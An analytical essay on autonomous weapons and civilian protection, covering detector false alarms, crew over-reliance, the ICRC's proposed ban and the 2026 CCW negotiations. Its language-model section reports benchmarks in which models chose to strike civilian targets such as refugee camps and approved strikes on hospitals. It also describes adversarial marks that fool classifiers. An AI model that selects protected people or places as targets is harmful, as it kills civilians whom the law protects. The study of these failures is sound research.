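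An alert can protect civilians only if someone takes it seriously. Suppose an unnoticed civilian is present at five of every 1,000 strikes, and the program detects three of them but also raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the other strikes. The crews will receive about 53 alerts, of which three are real. After a few weeks of false alarms, a tired crew may start dismissing alerts. Cancelling strikes automatically would prevent this, but the army would lose about 50 lawful strikes to save civilians at three. When a strike can wait, it is probably better to pause it until someone has looked at the picture again.

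### Reliance and wider use

Critics of stopping detectors can object that crews will be less careful if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. Commanders might also order strikes that they would otherwise have considered too risky. If each mistaken attack kills one protected person, then

deaths = attacks ordered × share that are mistaken × share of mistakes the detector misses

In the earlier example, this was 100 × 0.10 × 0.40, or four deaths, compared with ten without the detector. Deaths would return to ten if crews became careless and the share of mistaken attacks rose to 25 per cent, or if the share stayed at 10 per cent but commanders ordered 250 attacks. The benefit would also disappear if the number of attacks and the share of mistakes each rose by about 60 per cent.

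Galliott and Scholz also worry that operators of more complex systems may come to rely on them for difficult decisions and lose some of their own moral skill. They expect MinAI to avoid this because normal targeting procedures stay in place. That is only partly reassuring, because the procedures may stay the same on paper while people follow them less carefully. A lawyer who used to spend an hour looking for a hospital may spend ten minutes, knowing that the weapon will also check for one. Over time, the crew may treat the absence of an alarm as permission to fire, so that a detector meant only to stop attacks comes close to authorizing them.

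An army could measure whether the detector makes crews careless. During exercises, it could secretly turn the detector off for some crews and compare their mistakes with those of crews who had never used it. It could also publish the number of strikes before and after introducing the detector. The objection is a better reason to collect these figures than to leave the detector out, because crews already attack protected people by mistake. If the detector catches 60 per cent of those mistakes, crews would have to become quite a lot more careless before it made things worse.

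### What happens when people learn the rule?

People change their behaviour once they discover which features attract or prevent an attack. Suppose a district has 50 fighters and 500 farmers, and a weapon targets anyone who carries a rifle in the open. At first 40 fighters and 50 farmers do, so 56 per cent of the people it targets are civilians. When the fighters learn the rule, 30 of those 40 hide their rifles. The weapon now targets 10 fighters and 50 farmers, so 83 per cent are civilians.

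Then the farmers learn the rule too, and all but ten of them leave their rifles at home. The share of civilians among the people marked falls to 50 per cent, and the army may report that its weapon has become more accurate. This improvement leaves the farmers who disarmed unable to protect their sheep. The ten who still carry rifles may not have heard about the rule, or may have more to fear from wolves or thieves, but the law still protects them.

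A rule based on gatherings or journeys could do wider harm if villagers stopped holding councils, going to funerals or rushing to help after an explosion. The weapon's error rate would not include this harm because it does not count activities that people give up.

A rule loses its value faster when fighters give up little by avoiding the feature it relies on. They can take off a camouflage jacket in seconds, but they can't stop firing at troops without giving up at least part of the fight, which is another advantage of the conduct rule. Limits on location fall somewhere in between. If a weapon never strikes near schools, fighters can move next to one, although it may be a poor place to control the road from.

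Stopping detectors give fighters a reason to imitate protected people, for instance by misusing a red cross or pretending to surrender. Galliott and Scholz answer that MinAI should react only to an *unexpected* emblem. If the planners already know about a red cross on an ammunition truck and have judged it false, the weapon can ignore it. This is sensible, but the detector no longer helps when the planners are wrong. If they mistakenly conclude that a hospital has become a command post, they will also tell the weapon to ignore its red cross.

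Someone could also try to fool the software without fooling people. Galliott and Scholz consider a red cross that only the weapon can recognise, and a real one damaged so that the weapon misses it but people see ordinary wear. They describe an experiment in which researchers put similar marks on stop signs, and a classifier mistook every one for a speed-limit sign. A second team found that object detectors, which locate the sign in a whole scene, still recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that works from every angle and distance, but they call for more research.

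The MinAI proposal would also open the software and training images to everyone, so that outsiders can find such weaknesses. Publishing a rule that permits attacks would help fighters evade it, but it would also let farmers know what to avoid. Secrecy doesn't last long in either case, because survivors can see who was attacked and infer the rule.

### Can language models close the gap?

A language model can take a rule in ordinary words as input, so a developer might hope to write the constraint as "do not attack civilians". To follow it, the model would have to get the rule right, get the facts right and act on both. Tests of language models often measure only one of these three.

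Language models know the rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, averaging 95.4 per cent across the categories, and the weakest model reached 81.1 per cent. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33 per cent. Some questions are easy, though. In one published example, the two wrong answers are that an attack may never harm civilians and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection.

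The questions also give the model the facts. The same example begins by stating that an attack will probably cause 15 civilian casualties, an estimate that somebody would have to make in practice. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not cover uncertain sensor data or deception by an enemy.

Models also usually refuse to help with an obvious crime. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models with 322 requests to violate the ICRC's 161 rules of customary IHL. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. Mavi and colleagues found more weaknesses when a request used technical language or asked for computer code. But a crew about to kill civilians by mistake will usually ask for help attacking militants, because it believes that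 is who they are. A model that relies on this description has no reason to refuse.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested what models choose to attack when nobody asks them to break the law. In each simulation, six copies of one model each played a country in a 14-turn air war. Each country chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included diplomatic messages and strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armies. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models.

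| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each type of strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on a few historical cases. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have made the models look safer.

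The list plainly named its civilian targets, including "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", and the models sometimes chose them anyway, so these errors were not caused by misperception. The frequencies should not be taken as forecasts, because half of the available actions were strikes, which, as Drinkall notes, may have encouraged aggression, and there were no human players for comparison. Each simulation also had room for 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 used little more than 1 per cent of them on civilian targets, but a single deliberate strike on a refugee camp is a serious failure.

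Newer models did better in a different test, though not perfectly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) turned 136 engagements from conflicts since 1945 into anonymous written scenarios and asked nine models for a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 made a lawful recommendation in 92.0 per cent of the situations where a legal constraint applied, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 88.5 per cent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent.

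Military lawyers wrote the scoring checklists, but three of the nine tested models, including the top two, applied them as judges. This may have favoured those models slightly. The models that most often mentioned the relevant legal constraint also complied most often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because a model fails to notice that a rule applies. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

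The small models matter because a drone that has lost contact with its operator must use whatever computer it carries. When the researchers compressed these models to save memory, their compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent, and they still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to decide. Better small models and better chips will probably narrow this gap. Li and colleagues also report that models did much worse when the scenarios lacked information, and better legal knowledge cannot supply those missing facts.

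*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can establish the facts for itself. In its simulation, language models direct a team of drones that defends an area against intruders. Part of the evaluation is classifying contacts from images, which the written tests leave out. The experiment involves no people, but distinction also depends on this step. A model instructed to spare civilian aircraft could still misclassify one in an image and send a drone to ram it.

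The design also shows how a rule that prevents an attack can depend on one that permits it. A separate safety program normally keeps the defenders at a distance from the intruders. When the language model gives a defender the role "neutralize", the safety program drops that limit so that the defender can ram its target. A wrong identification can therefore remove the limit that would have kept the defender from ramming the wrong target.

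At the checkpoint, a good language model could do better than any of the four fixed rules. It might detect that the man by the sandbags has not moved for ten minutes, or that the farmer arrived with sheep, and request a second look before making a recommendation. But it could also wrongly describe the man by the sandbags, who is unconscious, as "a soldier lying in a firing position", apply the law correctly to that description and recommend an attack. It also could not determine from the video whether the cook was a soldier or a civilian contractor.

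## Do these limits justify a ban on targeting people autonomously?

No classifier can tell an army cook from a contractor's cook by looking at them, but that alone does not justify banning autonomous attacks on people. Artillery shells do not distinguish between them either, yet armies may lawfully fire shells because the person who fires has to judge beforehand who is likely to be where the shell lands. The limits of recognition justify a ban only if the people who use autonomous weapons cannot make up for what the software misses, or if others cannot rely on them to do so.

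### What the ICRC wants to prohibit

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed that states add two rules to a draft text on autonomous weapons. The first would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

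At the checkpoint, the first rule would prohibit every target profile that picks out people, whether by legal category, appearance or conduct. This includes "attack anyone who is firing at our troops", even though that profile would seldom lead to an attack on a protected person. The rule would still allow a drone to look for the armoured car, although the explosion might kill everyone at the barrier. Because the ban depends on what triggers the weapon, weapons that comply with it could still kill large numbers of soldiers.

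The ICRC gives its main reason for a ban in its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using these weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violating IHL. Its concern covers wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

The strength of this claim depends on the battlefield as well as the software. It is convincing for a town where few people are fighters, because most of the people that a 95 per cent accurate classifier marked as fighters there would be civilians. It is less convincing for a stretch of front that civilians have left, especially if the commander has just looked at the trench and the drone will be active for only two minutes. Some of the soldiers in that trench may be unconscious or trying to surrender, and nobody has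 published an error rate for recognising either. But soldiers who storm a trench also run a significant risk of killing such people, and the law does not forbid them to attack. The ICRC's judgement seems fair for now, though a good test of surrender recognition could change that.

### Tanks, radars and a bus

Under Article 52 of AP I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature, so its status does not depend on how it is being used, but a civilian bus's status can. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus is a military objective only until the soldiers get off, and a drone that still has it in its target profile an hour later would kill the civilian passengers.

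Tanks also suit machine learning better than people do, because an annotator can usually check the label "tank" against the picture. A system hardly needs a classifier to identify some military objects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners, and that nobody could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship.

According to the same article, missiles that home in on radar signals may still strike a civilian radar station, and some anti-tank weapons, which detect vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, can mistake farm machinery for a tank. Better sensors should prevent many of these mistakes, because a combine harvester and a tank are physically different.

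They would not prevent mistakes that arise because a target's legal status depends on more than its type. An armoured ambulance can be the same model as a troop carrier. A burnt-out tank that children climb on still looks like a tank, but destroying it would not offer the definite military advantage, in the circumstances at the time, that Article 52 also requires. A tank's crew may also have surrendered, and a weapon built to detect only tanks would not detect that.

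The restriction would also have military drawbacks. Both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and transport assault troops. A drone limited to military objectives by nature would have to let a van full of assault troops pass. Armies might then use more vans, which would put civilian vans at greater risk from weapons that people steer.

Even so, the second rule may matter as much as the first. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks. Its target profile did not represent people, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered the attack, but the restriction to military objectives by nature would have.

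### A command centre, a bomb and a drone

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that poor recognition does not justify a ban, because the principle of distinction governs attacks rather than weapons. A rifle or a hand grenade cannot tell civilians from combatants, and the law does not require it to. The person who uses a weapon has to know its faults and use it only where they will do acceptably little harm.

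The article's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Most of the people inside are soldiers, but there are usually five to ten civilians too, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen people work in the office building next door. In this example, the command centre is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate.

The attacker can use a precision-guided bomb or a small autonomous drone with a gun. The bomb would destroy the building and kill everyone in it, with a small risk to the offices next door. The drone recognises combat dress very reliably and hand-held weapons less reliably. It would kill every soldier and also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and the attacker knows this.

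The bomb would be proportionate, so the drone must be too, since it kills no more civilians and probably fewer. Article 57 requires an attacker to choose means that minimise incidental harm to civilians. The paper therefore concludes that dropping the bomb would be illegal if the drone were available.

The comparison is sound within its limits, but the drone is oddly designed. It finds the soldiers by their combat dress, so the weapon detector doesn't help find them and only causes cleaners to be killed. The same Article 57 would require the commander to switch the detector off if he could. Making the drone poor at recognising uniforms would fix the example.

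A harder problem is that the example counts only civilians. The bomb kills everybody at once, but the drone goes from room to room, and some soldiers may surrender before it reaches them. Suppose the building holds 40 soldiers and ten of them surrender during the attack. A drone that cannot recognise surrender kills all 40, as the bomb would have, but ten were hors de combat when it shot them, whereas nobody had surrendered when the bomb fell. The drone still kills fewer people overall, because it kills fewer civilians, but Article 41 prohibits ten of the killings, so a lower death toll does not by itself make the attack lawful. It would be perverse to tell the commander to use the bomb instead, but he needs a drone that can spare people who surrender.

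### Are the cleaners targets?

Critics can also object that the two weapons kill civilians in legally different ways. The bomb kills a cleaner because she is near something the attacker may destroy, while the drone selects her and shoots her. AP I permits incidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive, but it forbids making civilians the object of attack, however few of them die.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers by considering whether the commander broke the law when he launched the drone, or the drone broke it when it fired. It argues that the commander did not, because he directed the drone at a command centre, which is a military objective, and his intention was the same as it would have been with the bomb. If his fault was to use a weapon that distinguishes badly, using the bomb would be worse, because it cannot distinguish at all. The drone cannot break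 the law either, the article argues, because AP I defines attacks as "acts of violence" and a machine does not act. It executes a process, much as a guided missile follows its programming.

The point about the drone is right, and the ICRC agrees that the law's duties fall on people. The defence of the commander is weaker because it treats the building as the target in both cases. The bomb is plainly aimed at the building, but the drone leaves it standing and kills particular people inside, according to a rule whose effects the commander knew. If he had instead sent soldiers with orders to shoot anyone holding a long object, few people would call the cleaner's death incidental just because he had sent them to a command centre.

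A defender of the article could reply that the commander's rule was to shoot *armed* people and that the cleaner died by mistake. Every commander knows that tired soldiers will occasionally mistake a mop for a rifle, and nobody says that he has therefore targeted cleaners. This reply works well if the drone's errors are rare and scattered. It is much weaker if the commander knows that the drone will shoot anyone who is mopping, because he can then predict which civilians his rule will select. The difference is one of degree, and the drone in the example is closer to the order about long objects than to the tired soldiers.

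The dispute also depends on whether the raid counts as one attack or several. The article assesses the raid as a whole, while the ICRC would have the commander judge each possible strike separately. On the ICRC's view, a shot at a cleaner is not a side effect of attacking the building.

Even on the article's view, the example supports only a narrow class of uses. The walls limit the harm to about ten civilians, and the alternative is a bomb that the law would allow. Neither condition holds for a drone that searches a town of 9,900 civilians for 100 fighters. AP I forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate targets in a town as a single target, so no army could lawfully flatten the town to kill the fighters. The drone's defenders therefore cannot justify its mistakes by arguing that a lawful bomb would be worse.

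### Would a ban do better than case-by-case judgement?

The article concludes that the principle of distinction cannot support a blanket prohibition, because some uses will always be lawful. This is a persuasive reading of existing law, but the ICRC describes its proposals as additions to that law, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. States may ban a weapon that armies could sometimes use lawfully. Many have banned anti-personnel mines, although a fenced minefield in an empty desert endangers few civilians.

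Whether a ban is wise depends partly on how many lawful uses it would prevent. Suppose commanders consider 100 deployments against people, of which 20 would be lawful, and judge each one correctly four times out of five. They will approve 16 lawful deployments and 16 unlawful ones. A ban that everyone obeyed would prevent both, which seems worthwhile if the unlawful ones kill many civilians. If 80 of the 100 would be lawful, the same commanders will approve 64 lawful deployments and only four unlawful ones, and the ban looks much worse. The ICRC's doubt about realistic combat situations is in effect a belief that the first case is closer to the truth, but nobody has counted what share of deployments would be lawful.

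A flat ban is also easier to apply than a judgement about each deployment, since a lawyer can check whether the target profile includes people without having to estimate how many civilians are in the area. Compliance is harder to verify from outside, because ordinary detectors often recognise both people and vehicles, and at least one targeting module on the market lets the operator choose infantry or cars. An army could buy a drone for use against tanks and change the setting in the field to target people. States could instead allow attacks on people within tight limits of place and time, but outsiders would find those limits even harder to check.

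### If recognition were perfect

Some arguments for a ban do not depend on recognition mistakes. The ICRC warns that police and security forces might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons outside war, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire these weapons. Better recognition does not solve these problems and may make them worse, because a government that wanted to kill protest leaders would find an accurate weapon more useful than an inaccurate one.

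The argument from dignity is that nobody, not even a lawful target, should be killed because sensor readings matched a profile, since no human has considered him as a person. On 3 December 2026, a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, renewed the call for a ban. But a gunner who fires at a distant trench hasn't considered his victims individually either, so proponents of the argument have to explain why selection by a machine is worse. They may be able to, but error rates can't settle the question.

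The argument from responsibility depends more on machines making mistakes. When a machine kills the wrong person, the commander can blame the programmer, and the programmer can blame the training data. If the machine never misidentified anyone, there would be far fewer wrongful deaths for people to deny responsibility for.

### The expert group's text

States have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to draw up, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

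The report's definition covers weapons that can pick out and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator stepping in. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and notes that earlier drafts required a system's parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final version requires only that they operate together. On his reading, the final wording could cover sensors and analytical software elsewhere in a network simply because they can contribute to an attack.

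The definition excludes systems whose users choose the specific target or specific group of targets. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a particular formation picked out by the attacker is a specific group, but a class of targets from which the machine selects is not. The definition would therefore probably exclude a drone sent by a crew against the three soldiers the crew can see at the barrier, but it would cover a drone the crew tells to find armed men near the checkpoint.

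Recent versions of the text have not contained the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, prohibited weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" and attacks on civilians, both of which are already unlawful. It also included a version of the other proposal, under which states would keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". That phrase is looser than "military objectives by nature", and might be read to include the bus while it carries soldiers. The draft of July 2026 no longer contained this restriction, and the ICRC asked for a stricter one in its place.

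日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of the adopted elements. They call for a responsible human chain of command, appropriate limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and safeguards by states against biased data and operators' excessive trust in machines. They also affirm that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles. It said that a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but did not reach the final text.

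Some governments accepted the text only because it commits them to little. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that references to human judgement and control do not require constant direct control of a weapon. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

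### The Review Conference of November 2026

By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

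The CCW's parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. 日本時事新聞 sets out the main proposals.

| Proposal | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
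| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could update a non-binding document more easily as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. The command-centre example supports this claim, but a weapon that reduces harm in some uses can still need legal limits on its other uses.

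The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

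The conference ended early on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes further than the expert group's previous task, which was to draft only elements of an instrument. The group will recommend in its 2028 report whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. But the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

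A treaty made outside the CCW would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. 日本時事新聞 sees this as a reason for Japan to stay with the consensus process, since its neighbours' weapons would otherwise remain unregulated. But consensus may also leave them unregulated, because any neighbour that belongs to the CCW can block a binding rule. The expert group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027 and will start from elements that do not prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people.
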